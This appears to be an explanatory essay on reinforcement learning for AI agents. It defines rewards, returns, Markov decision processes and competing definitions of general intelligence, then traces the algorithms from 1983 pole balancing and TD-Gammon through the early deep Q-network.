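# Reinforcement learning in AI agents, and how close current architectures are to general intelligence

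## Agents, rewards and general intelligence: the basic terms

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves at a task by trying actions and receiving a number, called the reward, that depends on the results. Its ideas come from the psychology of animal learning and the mathematics of optimal control, which developed largely separately until the 1980s. *Reinforcement Learning*, a short history by the US National Science Foundation, covers the field from a 1980s program that learned to balance a pole on a moving cart to AlphaGo, which played the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton, who did much of the founding work, shared the 2024 Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science.

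Reinforcement learning now matters mostly because of AI agents, which are large language models (networks that first learn to predict the next piece of text) set to work on long tasks such as writing software or operating a computer. Before 2024, AI companies spent most of their computing power on the prediction stage. Since then they have moved a growing share to later training stages, many of which use reinforcement learning, according to Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (2025). Researchers disagree about how close the resulting agents are to general intelligence, and about how many further design advances are needed to reach it. They disagree partly about the facts and partly about what the terms mean, so this section defines the terms first.

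### Agent, environment, reward

Every reinforcement learning problem has an agent and an environment. The agent observes the environment and chooses an action, the environment changes, and the agent receives a new observation and a reward before the cycle repeats. The environment includes everything the agent cannot change at will. Even a robot's motors usually count as part of the environment, because the agent can only send them signals. For a coding agent, the environment is the files, the command line and the programs that test the code.

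An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. Murphy (2024) writes it in *Reinforcement Learning* as π(a|s), the probability of taking action a in state s, where the state is the situation the agent is in. A policy can be a table with one row per state, but in every large system of the past decade it is a neural network.

Rewards can train an agent that doesn't understand instructions. Legg and Hutter (2007) point out in *Universal Intelligence* that instructions presuppose language, so explaining a task to a dog or a cat doesn't work. A trainer rewards the right behavior instead. Rewards also work for a program, and they are flexible, since the designer can attach them to winning a game, solving a puzzle or anything else that can be measured with a number. The drawback is that the agent learns to collect whatever the designer actually rewarded. A chess program that earns points for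 capturing pieces may learn to capture them even when doing so loses the game.

An agent that cared only about the next reward would never make a sacrifice for a later gain. Training therefore aims at the return, the sum of all future rewards, usually with later ones counted for less:

G(t) = r(t+1) + γ r(t+2) + γ² r(t+3) + …

Here r(t+1) is the reward that follows the action at time t, and γ (gamma) is the discount, a number between 0 and 1. The discount keeps the sum finite when a task has no end, and it favors reaching a goal sooner. Murphy also notes that an agent with discount γ behaves as if there were a probability of 1 − γ that the task ends at the next step. The discount therefore sets how far ahead the agent looks. Legg and Hutter calculate that γ = 0.95 gives a horizon of about 1/(1 − 0.95), or 20 steps, which is enough for tic-tac-toe but too short for many other tasks.

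### The Markov decision process and the Bellman equation

The standard mathematical form of the problem is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a discount, and a function p(s′, r | s, a), which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to the next state s′ with reward r. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. The state must therefore include any information from the past that affects what happens next. A single photograph of a ball in flight does not meet this requirement, because it shows where the ball is but not where it is going. Two photographs taken in quick succession come much closer to meeting it.

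Often the agent cannot see the whole state. Murphy gives the example of a maze in which the agent sees only what is in front of it, so it may see the same view of a door in several places that each require a different move. Such a problem is called a partially observable Markov decision process, and the agent needs some memory of what it saw earlier. Most practical tasks for AI agents are of this kind. For example, a screenshot of a web page does not show what is stored on the server.

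The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there on if it follows its policy. Values obey a relation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, who developed it in the 1950s:

v(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Σ p(s′, r | s, a) [ r + γ v(s′) ]

The inner sum runs over every possible next state s′ and reward r. The value of a state is the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the actions the policy might take and the outcomes that might follow. For the best possible policy, a maximum over actions replaces the average, because that policy always takes the action with the highest expected return.

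For example, suppose a corridor has three squares in a row, A, B and C, with an exit to the right of C. On each step the agent moves left or right. Moving right from C leaves the corridor and earns a reward of 1, and every other move earns 0. The discount is 0.9, and the policy is always to move right. From C the agent earns the reward at once and nothing follows, so C is worth 1. From B it earns 0 and arrives at C, so B is worth 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. From A it earns 0 and arrives at B, so A is worth 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Working backward from the exit, the Bellman equation gives each square's value from the immediate reward and the value of the next square, so there is no need to add up all the later rewards each time.

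A square's value depends on the agent's policy as well as on the square's position. If the agent instead chooses left or right by coin toss at every square, and a move left from A leaves it in A, the three equations depend on one another and have to be solved together. The values are then about 0.429, 0.524 and 0.736. They are lower, although the corridor is the same, because the agent takes longer on average to reach the reward, and discounting reduces the value of later rewards.

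With three squares and known rules, the equations are easy to solve by hand. In larger problems, the agent usually does not know the probabilities p and has to estimate values from experience, and there are often far too many states to list in a table. Much of the field's history consists of finding ways around these two obstacles.

### Exploration and credit assignment

An agent that learns from experience has to decide what experience to get. Legg and Hutter compare two agents over 100 steps. The first quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per step and keeps using it, for a total of about 90. The second tries different actions for 80 steps, earning an average of 0.2, then finds a way to earn 1.0 per step and finishes with 36. If both continue to step 1,000, the second agent leads by 936 to 900. Which agent does better depends on how long the task lasts, and an agent in the middle of a task cannot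 know whether there is anything better to find. This is called the exploration problem. A crude remedy is to take the action that looks best most of the time and a random action otherwise, say on one step in ten.

Random exploration rarely succeeds when a task requires many correct choices in a row. In a longer corridor of 20 squares, where any wrong move sends the agent back to the start, an agent that chooses by coin toss gets through on about one attempt in a million. Each additional square doubles the average number of attempts needed. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) states that under uniform exploration, regret (the reward an agent loses compared with the best policy) can grow exponentially with the length of the task. Language models face the same difficulty. If a model never solves a given kind of problem, Understanding AI notes, the training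 algorithm has nothing to reinforce. A model that has already learned from a great deal of human text starts with a fair chance of producing a correct solution, which is one reason it is hard to say how much of a modern agent's ability comes from reinforcement learning itself.

Credit assignment is the other recurring difficulty. Suppose a coding agent makes sixty edits and the tests then fail. Just one edit may have caused the failure, but the agent receives a single reward for the whole attempt. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, described the problem in 1961 as how to distribute credit for a success among the many decisions that contributed to it. According to *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, an agent can use the states it sees along the way, and any rewards it collects there, to work out which actions made the policy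 good or bad. This lets it break one large decision into a series of small ones.

Values let the agent judge a move before it reaches the exit. In the corridor with the coin-tossing policy, moving from B to C takes the agent from a square worth 0.524 to one worth 0.736, so the move was evidently good. Temporal-difference learning is based on this observation. It improves each estimate by comparing it with the reward received plus the next estimate. Waiting until the end and crediting every action in the attempt equally also works, but the agent then needs many more attempts to distinguish the useful actions from those that just happened to be in the same attempt.

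### How it differs from supervised learning

Most machine learning is supervised. The system learns from examples that come with the correct answer, such as photographs labeled "cat" or "dog", and applies what it has learned to new cases. In reinforcement learning, the agent receives a reward that measures how well it did but isn't given the correct action, so it has to try other actions to find out whether they would have been better. Amii's *Reinforcement Learning (RL)*, an introduction by the Canadian research institute where Sutton works, stresses that supervised systems learn from a dataset prepared in advance, whereas a reinforcement learning agent generates its own data by acting.

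An experiment from around 2009 shows the practical consequences of this difference. Stephane Ross, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, recorded himself playing a kart-racing video game and trained a network to press the buttons he would have pressed. In Understanding AI's account, the kart drove properly for a few seconds, then drifted to one side and fell off the track. Ross was a good driver who had rarely been near the edge, so the recordings contained almost nothing about how to get back from there, and each small mistake put the network in a situation less like those it had trained on. He and his adviser Drew Bagnell called these compounding errors. They fixed the problem by letting the network drive while Ross pressed the buttons he would have used, then retraining it on those corrections. After a few laps, the kart stayed on the track.

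That fix involved no reward, and strictly speaking it was still imitation. It helped because the learner practiced on its own mistakes, and reinforcement learning provides such practice without a human having to correct each one. In a 2025 comparison by researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities, which Understanding AI also describes, one group of models learned new problems by imitation and another by reinforcement learning. The imitating models usually progressed faster on problems like those in training. On less familiar problems they got worse as training went on, while the other models did almost as well as on familiar ones. But the self-driving company Waymo found in 2022 that combining the two methods gave better driving than either alone. It is easier to collect examples of good driving than to write a formula that rewards it. Language models also begin with imitation,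 since their pretraining consists of predicting text that people wrote.

### Neural networks and the two senses of "architecture"

A neural network is a mathematical function with very many adjustable settings, called weights. Its inputs are numbers, such as the brightness of pixels or codes for pieces of text. Each layer of the network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, applies a simple curve to the sums and passes them to the next layer. Training changes the weights by gradient descent, which measures the error of the output, calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower that error, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it. For example, a network with a single weight of 2 that multiplies its input turns an input of 3 into 6. If the right answer is 9, the squared error is 9. The slope of the error with respect to the weight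 is −18, so a step of one hundredth of that size raises the weight to 2.18. The output becomes 6.54 and the squared error falls to about 6.05. Training a large language model repeats this step for billions of weights at once, over an enormous number of examples. Reinforcement learning has no right answer to measure against, and its algorithms differ mainly in what they use instead. Policy gradient methods, for instance, adjust the weights to make actions more probable when they led to better results than expected.

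In the narrow sense, a system's architecture is the structure of its neural network, including the number of layers, how they connect, and what operations each performs. Almost all large language models use the transformer architecture, introduced in 2017. This sense excludes the network's weights and training method, so two networks with the same architecture can have entirely different abilities. In the broad sense, architecture also includes the parts of the system around the network, such as its memory, any search procedure that looks ahead before the system acts, and the loops through which it keeps learning.

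A model's performance can depend heavily on its harness, the software around it that gives it tools, stores its notes and decides what it sees at each step. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a report by ARC Prize, an organization that builds tests of machine intelligence, gives one model's best score on a set of unfamiliar games as 62.7% with a harness that kept only the notes the model chose to carry forward. The best score was 99.9% with a harness that preserved the model's earlier reasoning between steps and condensed long histories. Almost all of this difference is architectural if "architecture" includes the harness, but none of it is if the word is used narrowly. Estimates of how many architectural advances remain are therefore hard to compare without knowing which sense the forecaster has in mind.

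### Four definitions of general intelligence

Researchers agree even less on what general intelligence is than on how to reach it. In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter gathered dozens of definitions from psychologists and AI researchers. Some are about reaching goals, others about adapting with too little knowledge or making the best use of limited time. According to *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), they examined more than 70. Four definitions are especially useful here because they would classify the same machine differently.

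Legg and Hutter's own definition is that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They turn it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all environments μ that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward agent π can expect in environment μ, so the definition builds on reinforcement learning. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each additional bit halves an environment's weight. Simple environments therefore count most, and an agent that misses simple patterns scores badly no matter how well it handles complicated ones.

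Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, gets a very low score because it can only play chess. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward, and takes a random action one time in ten, scores higher. On this definition generality comes in degrees, and a system can have some of it while being good at very little. The definition's weakness is that nobody can calculate the score, since no program can compute K for every environment. It also sets no threshold above which a system counts as generally intelligent. Legg and Hutter doubt that people would score especially well, given how much of the human brain is specialized for human senses.

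ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can learn every skill a person can learn, just as efficiently as a person can. Having a skill already is not enough to qualify. To measure efficiency, ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play its games and took, for each level, the median number of actions among those who finished it. An AI system that needs more actions than that counts as a less efficient learner. The measure includes only experience within the new game. A language model has already processed far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and reasonable people disagree about whether the measure should include that too.

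Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, uses a stricter definition. In an interview with CMSWire, he defined AGI as a system with every cognitive ability that people have, "and I mean all", up to the highest human levels. He rejected the suggestion that AI had already met this standard and criticized the use of the term for marketing. In February 2026 he said that his definition had never changed and proposed an "Einstein test" for it, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026). Because the definition requires every human cognitive ability, a critic can show that a system is not AGI by identifying one that it lacks.

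OpenAI's Charter, which the software developer Simon Willison dates to April 2018, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." This definition is based on a system's output, regardless of how it acquired its skills. A system could fall short at some kinds of work and still qualify, but matching humans at the rest would not be enough. The wording does not exclude physical work, though much of the debate assumes it does. The definition has also had practical importance. Willison raises it in connection with an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft whose terms depended on knowing when AGI had arrived. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the principles OpenAI published in 2026 give AGI less prominence than the charter did.

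These definitions can classify the same system differently. A system trained on the records of every occupation that outperformed most professionals at their jobs, but couldn't learn a new card game, would meet OpenAI's definition and fail ARC Prize's. ARC Prize's definition would instead cover a system that could learn any skill as fast as a person but had not yet been taught an occupation, which OpenAI's would exclude. Hassabis would accept neither system as described. Legg and Hutter's formula would give each a score, but it sets no threshold for general intelligence.

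The definitions above concern general intelligence at or above the human level, while "primitive general intelligence" has no standard definition. Here it means a system that can learn most tasks a person can, though less well than an expert. Like ARC Prize's definition, this one is about learning, but it doesn't require human efficiency and covers most tasks rather than any. It still requires nearly the same breadth, so Deep Blue would not qualify however well it played chess. A language model can often pick up a new task from instructions and a few examples within a single conversation, but its weights don't change, and what it worked out is lost afterward unless the harness stores it. Current agents are much closer to primitive general intelligence if this counts as learning than if learning requires a lasting change in the system.

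## Pole balancing and backgammon: the learning algorithms of 1983 to 1995

*Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems* (Barto, Sutton and Anderson, 1983) describes a program that learned to balance a pole hinged to a moving cart and could do nothing else. One component chose actions and another predicted reward, a division that many later systems kept, including some that train language models.

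The design grew out of a theory about the brain. Harry Klopf, a US Air Force researcher, had proposed that a single neuron adjusts its own connections to receive more of certain inputs and less of others. Barto's group at the University of Massachusetts built simulated neurons that worked this way to see what they could learn. Barto has not dropped the idea that neurons are reinforcement learning agents, though in an interview with Brodsky, *Pioneering reinforcement learning researcher contemplates AI's future*, he concedes that it is an "unusual hypothesis".

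### The pole and its 162 boxes

The cart runs on a short track, and the pole can tip left or right. At each step the program pushes the cart one way or the other with a fixed force. It observes the cart's position and speed, the pole's angle, and how fast that angle is changing. The trial ends when the pole tips more than 12 degrees or the cart reaches the end of the track. The program receives a reward of −1 when the trial ends this way and zero at every other step. A trial can last thousands of steps, so the program has to work out which of its pushes led to the failure.

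The four measurements vary continuously, so a table cannot have a row for every state. The researchers divided their values into 3, 3, 6 and 3 ranges, which makes 162 combinations, or boxes. The program treats every situation within a box as identical. Selfridge, Sutton and Barto used the same division in 1985.

The boxes came from an earlier program called BOXES, which Donald Michie and R. A. Chambers published in 1968. The program needed no equations for the motion of the cart. It treated the system as a black box and learned from how the system responded, as *BOXES Learning to Control a Pole and Cart* explains. Each box held an instruction to push left or right. Politis and Licata (1983) describe the learning rule in *Study on Extremizing Adaptive Systems and Applications to Synthetic Aperture Radars*. When a trial ended, the program recorded how long the system had lasted after entering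 each box, and it kept whichever instruction had led to longer survival. The weakness of this rule is that the program learns only when it fails, so its learning slows down as it improves and fails less often.

### The actor and the critic

Barto, Sutton and Anderson's solution gave the program something to learn from at every step. One component chooses actions and has a weight for each box. It adds random noise to the current box's weight and pushes right if the result is zero or more, and left otherwise. The other component's weight for each box is its prediction of the reward to come. The components are now called the actor and the critic, and the three researchers titled their retrospective *Looking Back on the Actor-Critic Architecture*.

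The critic turns the rare external reward r into an internal one, r̂, that is available all the time:

r̂(t) = r(t) + γ p(t) − p(t−1)

Here p(t) is the critic's prediction for the current box and p(t−1) is its prediction for the previous one. Suppose the pole is close to falling, in a box with a prediction of −0.8, and a push moves the system into a safer box with a prediction of −0.3. The external reward is 0, so with a discount of 0.95 the internal reward is 0 + 0.95 × (−0.3) + 0.8 = 0.515. Because this is positive, the actor becomes more likely to repeat that push in the first box, even though the external reward was 0.

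The program uses the same number to correct the critic. If the pole falls from a box with a prediction of −0.9, the internal reward is −1 + 0.9 = −0.1, because the critic had already predicted most of the penalty. A fall from a box with a prediction near 0 produces a much larger correction. Each box also keeps a trace of recent visits that fades with time. The program changes the weights in proportion to these traces, so a fall mostly changes the weights of the boxes visited just before it.

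Politis and Licata report that in Barto's simulations, BOXES balanced the pole for about 4,000 steps on average after about 100 trials. In *Learning by State Recurrence Detection*, Rosen, Goodwin and Vidal report that the actor and critic exceeded 60,000 steps before the end of the hundredth trial, roughly fifteen times as long. But Rosen and colleagues also cite a BOXES run of 72,000 steps after 600 trials, so much of the actor and critic's advantage was in the speed of learning.

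Rosen and colleagues then measured what the critic contributed. They ran each version ten times for 100 trials, stopping any trial that reached 500,000 steps. By the end, the actor alone averaged 1,578 steps, and the actor with the critic averaged 131,297, about 83 times as many. A much cruder rule raised the average to 400,736 steps by rewarding the actor whenever the system returned to a box it had already visited during the trial, with larger rewards for quicker returns. This works because a pole that keeps swinging through the same few positions is not falling, but in a maze the same rule would reward walking in circles. A critic learns from experience which situations lead to failure, so the same method can also work on tasks where circling is useless.

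Politis and Licata wrote their own version of the program and found an error in the original code. When they corrected it, the program could no longer learn, because the pole reached its limit within a single step. They then replaced the simulated 0.25-meter pole with a 10-meter one, which falls more slowly, and the program balanced it for more than 10,000 steps on its 28th trial. The method still worked, but the original step counts may describe a somewhat different pole from the one the original researchers had in mind. In *Pole Balancing on a Real Rig Using a Reinforcement Learning Controller*, Jervis and Fallside (1992) applied the method to a physical pendulum, and it improved with practice. As far as they knew, no one had done this in real time before.

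The program learned to choose pushes entirely through reinforcement learning, but the researchers had supplied the boxes, which helped a great deal. In a doctoral thesis, Anderson (1986) replaced the boxes with neural networks that had to learn useful distinctions among states. According to Rosen and colleagues, the networks needed about 10,000 trials to learn to balance the pole for 7,000 steps. Boxes also become impractical with many measurements, because each additional measurement multiplies the number of boxes. Ten measurements with ten ranges each would require ten billion boxes.

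### Backpropagation and the decline of expert systems

Commercial AI in the early 1980s consisted mostly of expert systems, programs in which engineers wrote down the knowledge of specialists as if-then rules. Digital Equipment Corporation used one to work out which parts each computer order needed. Such rules were expensive to collect and update, and they failed on cases nobody had foreseen. The market for the specialized computers that ran many of these programs collapsed in 1987.

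Neural networks were coming back into favor at the same time. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had shown that a network with one layer of adjustable weights cannot compute some simple functions, such as "one or the other, but not both". Additional layers remove that limit, but they make the weights harder to correct, because there are no right answers to compare with the outputs of units inside the network. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized the solution, backpropagation, in 1986. Seppo Linnainmaa had published the underlying calculation in 1970, and Paul Werbos had proposed it for neural networks in 1974.

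Backpropagation works from the output toward the input. In a network that multiplies its input by a weight of 2 and the result by a weight of 0.5, an input of 3 becomes 6 and then 3. If the right answer is 5, the squared error is 4, and its slope with respect to the output is 2 × (3 − 5) = −4. The input to the second weight was 6, so the slope for that weight is −4 × 6 = −24. To go back one layer, the algorithm multiplies the −4 by the second weight, which gives −2, and then by the original input of 3, which gives −6 for the first weight. Both slopes are negative, so raising either weight slightly would reduce the error. One backward pass yields the slope for every weight and takes about as much computation as running the network forward.

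This solves the credit assignment problem within a network, where many weights contribute to one output. Reinforcement learning also has to divide credit over time, among many actions that contribute to one result.

### Temporal-difference learning

In a 1988 paper, Sutton extracted the critic's learning rule from the pole-balancing program and studied it as a general method of prediction, which he called temporal-difference learning. Suppose a forecaster estimates each day of the week whether it will rain on Saturday. A conventional learner waits until Saturday, then corrects every earlier forecast using what happened. A temporal-difference learner corrects Monday's forecast as soon as it has Tuesday's, which was made with more information. Sutton argued that this method takes less memory and less computing at any one time, and makes better use of experience, so its predictions become accurate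 sooner. He credited the earliest well-known use to Arthur Samuel, whose 1959 checkers program adjusted its evaluation of each position toward that of the next.

For a value function V, the update is:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γ V(s′) − V(s) ]

The step size α (alpha) sets how far the estimate moves, and the part in brackets is the temporal-difference error. Suppose the agent goes from a state with an estimate of 0.5 to one with an estimate of 0.8 and receives no reward. With a discount of 0.9, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.22. A step size of 0.1 moves the estimate by 0.022, to 0.522. The step is small because a single transition may be unusual and the 0.8 is itself an estimate.

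Learning from one's own estimates, known as bootstrapping, can be slow to start. In the three-square corridor, with all estimates at zero and a reward only at the exit, the agent's first successful run changes only the estimate for C, the square next to the exit, which rises to 0.1. On the second run some of that value passes back to B, whose estimate rises to 0.009, and A's estimate doesn't change until the third. Fading traces like those of the pole balancer speed this up by letting one error correct the estimates for several earlier states at once. In Sutton's version, TD(λ), a setting λ (lambda) between 0 and 1 controls how slowly the traces fade. At 0 the error corrects only the latest state's estimate, while at 1 the method amounts to waiting for the final result.

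### Q-learning and REINFORCE

A value function tells an agent how good a state is, but to choose an action it also has to know where each action leads. Christopher Watkins removed this requirement in a 1989 thesis at the University of Cambridge by learning a value Q(s, a) for each action in each state:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in the next state. Suppose the corridor agent moves right from B to C, and it currently estimates that move at 0.5. In C it estimates moving right at 1 and moving left at 0.81. The rule uses the larger value, 1, so the new estimate for the move from B is 0.5 + 0.1 × (0.9 × 1 − 0.5) = 0.54. The update would be the same if the agent then moved left, perhaps to explore. Q-learning is therefore an off-policy method, meaning that it learns about one policy (here, always taking the best action)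 while the agent follows another. This lets it learn from old recordings or from someone else's behavior.

Watkins and Peter Dayan proved in 1992 that Q-learning with a table of values finds the best policy if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. Such guarantees made reinforcement learning respectable among control engineers. Sutton, Barto and Williams (1991) presented reinforcement learning to these engineers as a simple, direct way to find the best control for a system with unknown dynamics, using Q-learning as their example.

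Ronald Williams, one of the three authors of the backpropagation paper, took a different route in 1992. His algorithm, REINFORCE, needs no values at all. It is the basic policy gradient method, and it changes the policy's weights θ (theta) directly:

θ ← θ + α G ∇ ln π(a|s)

G is the return that followed the action, and ∇ ln π(a|s) is the direction in which to change the weights to make that action more probable. The agent finishes an attempt, then applies the rule to each action it took. Actions followed by a large return get a large increase in probability. *Lecture 4* (2022), from a course at the University of Illinois Chicago, gives the full version, which also discounts later steps.

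This rule produces noisy updates. Suppose a policy has one weight, and a higher weight makes it more likely to choose right over left. The weight starts at 0, which makes the two equally likely. Left always earns a reward of 10, and right always earns 11. With a step size of 0.1, choosing right raises the weight by 0.55, and choosing left lowers it by 0.5. The weight rises by 0.025 on average, which correctly favors right, but each attempt moves it about twenty times as far, and half of them move it the wrong way.

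Subtracting a baseline from the return can reduce this noise. If the agent subtracts the average return of 10.5, right counts as +0.5 and left as −0.5. Choosing right then raises the weight by 0.025. Choosing left raises it by the same amount, because making a worse-than-average action less likely makes the other more likely. The average change is the same as before, but the noise is gone. *Lecture 4* shows that subtracting a baseline never alters the average change, because the probabilities of all actions add up to 1, so their changes must cancel out. The usual baseline is an estimate of the state's value, which the critic provided in 1983. Most methods for training language models by reinforcement learning descend from REINFORCE or from its combination with a critic.

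### TD-Gammon

Backgammon has about 10²⁰ positions, far too many to store in a table. Gerald Tesauro, a researcher at IBM, wanted to know whether temporal-difference learning could handle a problem of that size. His *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning* posed the question in general terms, and his *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (1995) reported on the program he used to answer it.

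TD-Gammon was a neural network that took the board encoded as 198 numbers and estimated the chances of each outcome of the game. The program played both sides, and for every roll it listed the legal moves, ran the network on each resulting position and played the move with the best estimate. After each move, TD(λ) used the difference between successive estimates as the error, and backpropagation adjusted the weights to reduce it. At the end of the game, the actual result replaced the next estimate. The network began with random weights, so its first games were aimless and could last hundreds of moves.

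Tesauro had already built a strong program, Neurogammon, by training a network on moves that human experts preferred. The first version of TD-Gammon had 40 hidden units (the units between input and output) and was given only the layout of the board and the rules. After roughly 300,000 games against itself, it played about as well as Neurogammon. This is the clearest evidence of what reinforcement learning contributed, since TD-Gammon learned without human games or expert advice about which features of a position matter.

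Version 1.0 had 80 hidden units, and its input now included features that Tesauro had designed for Neurogammon. It lost by a total of 13 points over 51 games against leading players. From version 2.0 on, the program also looked ahead to the opponent's possible replies. Version 2.1 trained on 1.5 million games and lost to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by a single point over 40 games. According to *TD-Gammon*, the world champion beat the program by only 8 points over 100 games in 1998. Tech Monitor reported that the program ran on an RS/6000, an ordinary IBM workstation. Self-play alone had brought the program to the level of the best earlier software, and adding expert features and a short search raised it to the level of the best human players.

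TD-Gammon also changed how people play. With certain opening rolls, such as a 4 and a 1, experts had usually moved a single piece to an exposed point, hoping to cover it on the next turn. TD-Gammon instead split its two rearmost pieces, a move that a program trained on expert play would have been unlikely to make. Robertie and others played out the positions many times and found that splitting was better, and the old move largely disappeared from tournaments.

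### Why the success did not spread

Other researchers tried TD-Gammon's method on chess and Go, but their programs played poorly. Reinforcement learning had some practical successes, including Robert Crites and Barto's system for dispatching elevators and Wei Zhang and Thomas Dietterich's system for scheduling, but nothing comparable to TD-Gammon appeared for years.

In the late 1990s Jordan Pollack and Alan Blair argued that TD-Gammon owed much of its success to the game of backgammon itself. The dice produce a wide variety of positions during self-play, so the program explores without having to make deliberately bad moves. In chess, two copies of a poor program can repeat the same poor games indefinitely. The dice also let weak players win sometimes, so there is something to learn from at every level of skill. A small change in position usually causes only a small change in the chance of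 winning, which suits a neural network, whereas in chess moving one piece by one square may turn a won game into a lost one.

To test this, Pollack and Blair trained a backgammon network without temporal-difference learning or backpropagation. They made a copy with slightly altered weights and played it against the original for a few games. If the copy won most of them, they moved the original's weights slightly toward the copy's. After 100,000 rounds, the network won about 40% of its games against Pubeval, a benchmark program that Tesauro had released. That is surprisingly good for so crude a method, and it supports the claim that backgammon is unusually easy to learn by self-play. It doesn't show that the learning algorithm was unimportant, because a player that loses to Pubeval is far below master level.

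The convergence proof for Q-learning assumed a table, where changing one entry doesn't affect the others. In a neural network, changing a weight to correct the estimate for one state also changes the estimates for many others. In the early 1990s, Bradtke pointed out in *Reinforcement Learning Applied to Linear Quadratic Regulation* that nobody had a proof for such networks. John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy then found an example with only two states and one weight in which learning fails. Whiteson (2020) explains the example in *Intro to Reinforcement Learning*.

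State 1 leads to state 2, state 2 leads back to itself, and every reward is zero. The program estimates the value of state 1 as w and the value of state 2 as 2w, so the correct value of w is 0. Suppose that w starts at 1, the discount is 0.9, the step size is 0.1, and the program updates only state 1. The error is 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8, so w rises to 1.08. This also raises the estimate for state 2 to 2.16, which makes the next error larger. Each update multiplies w by 1.08, and after a hundred updates w has passed 2,000. With any discount above 0.5, w grows without limit.

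Updates at state 2 would reduce w. The error there is 0.9 × 2w − 2w = −0.2w, and the update multiplies w by 0.96. One such update for each update at state 1 is not enough to stop w from growing, because 1.08 × 0.96 is still more than 1, but two are enough. An agent that learned from its own path would make many more than two, since it would reach state 2 and stay there. The estimates grow without limit only when the agent learns from states selected in some other way.

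This failure requires a combination of function approximation (a formula or network in place of a table), bootstrapping, and off-policy learning, which Sutton and Barto later named the deadly triad. Q-learning with a neural network has all three, while TD-Gammon had only the first two because it learned about the policy it was playing. Justin Boyan and Andrew Moore reported failures of this kind in 1995, one of them on a simple task in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to escape a valley. Whiteson notes that Sutton succeeded on the car problem a year later with an on-policy relative of Q-learning and a simpler, linear approximator.

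In *Deep Reinforcement Learning And The Deadly Triad*, a study of later deep networks, van Hasselt, Doron and Strub (2018) observe that several algorithms combine all three ingredients successfully, which means that the theory is incomplete. This may be partly because each ingredient can be present to a greater or lesser degree. Hanna, in lecture slides from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, notes that a larger network generalizes less from one state to another, and so behaves more like a table. In the 1990s, researchers had neither networks of that size nor the computers to train them.

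### The turn to statistical methods

By then most machine learning researchers were moving away from neural networks. Corinna Cortes and Vladimir Vapnik published the standard form of the support vector machine in 1995. It separates two classes of examples, such as spam and ordinary mail, with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. When no straight boundary exists, a function called a kernel compares the examples as if they had many more features, and a straight boundary may then separate them. Training has a single best solution, which the algorithm reliably finds. A neural network could end up with quite different weights and results depending on its starting weights, and networks with many layers were hard to train because the error signal tended to fade as it passed back toward the input.

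Support vector machines also came with a theory of how well they would do on new examples, and they did well on the datasets of the time, which often had only a few thousand examples. Boosting and random forests, which combine many decision trees, had similar advantages. Neural networks were still used for some purposes, notably in the systems that Yann LeCun and colleagues built at Bell Labs to read handwritten checks, but by the early 2000s they were out of fashion at the main conferences.

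Research on reinforcement learning continued in these years. In 1997, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved that on-policy temporal-difference learning converges with a linear approximator, and in 1998 Sutton and Barto published their textbook. A linear approximator adds up weighted features but doesn't learn them, so a person had to design the features for each new task, much as someone had chosen the 162 boxes for pole balancing. This remained the usual practice until interest in deep networks revived and, in 2013, one of them learned to play Atari games from screen pixels.

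## The deep Q-network and Atari games

The deep Q-network, or DQN, learned to play dozens of Atari video games from the pixels on the screen and the score. DeepMind, then a small London company, presented a first version in 2013 and published a fuller one in *Nature* in 2015, a year after Google bought the company. DQN's learning rule, Q-learning, dates from 1989. The new part was the type of neural network it used to estimate the values, which came from research on recognizing photographs.

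### The revival of deep networks

In 2006 Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues found a way to train networks with many layers, in which the error signal had tended to fade. They trained one layer at a time to model the output of the layer below it, without labels, and used backpropagation only to adjust the result. Other researchers moved the arithmetic to graphics processors, which were built for video games and do many multiplications at once. A simpler kind of unit, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, also kept the error signal from fading. With these changes and enough labeled examples, researchers no longer needed to train one layer at a time.

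The 2012 ImageNet competition, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, produced the result that convinced most of the field. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton trained a network, later called AlexNet, on 1.2 million photographs, using two gaming graphics cards for less than a week. The correct category was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

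AlexNet was a convolutional network, the type that LeCun's group had used to read checks. Each unit in such a network takes input from a small patch of the image, and all the units of one kind share a single set of weights, called a filter. The network applies the filter at every position in the image, so a filter that detects an edge can detect it anywhere. This design also needs far fewer weights than connecting every unit to every pixel. The first layer of the 2013 DQN had 16 filters with 4,096 weights in all, while a fully connected layer with the same number of units would have needed about 180 million.

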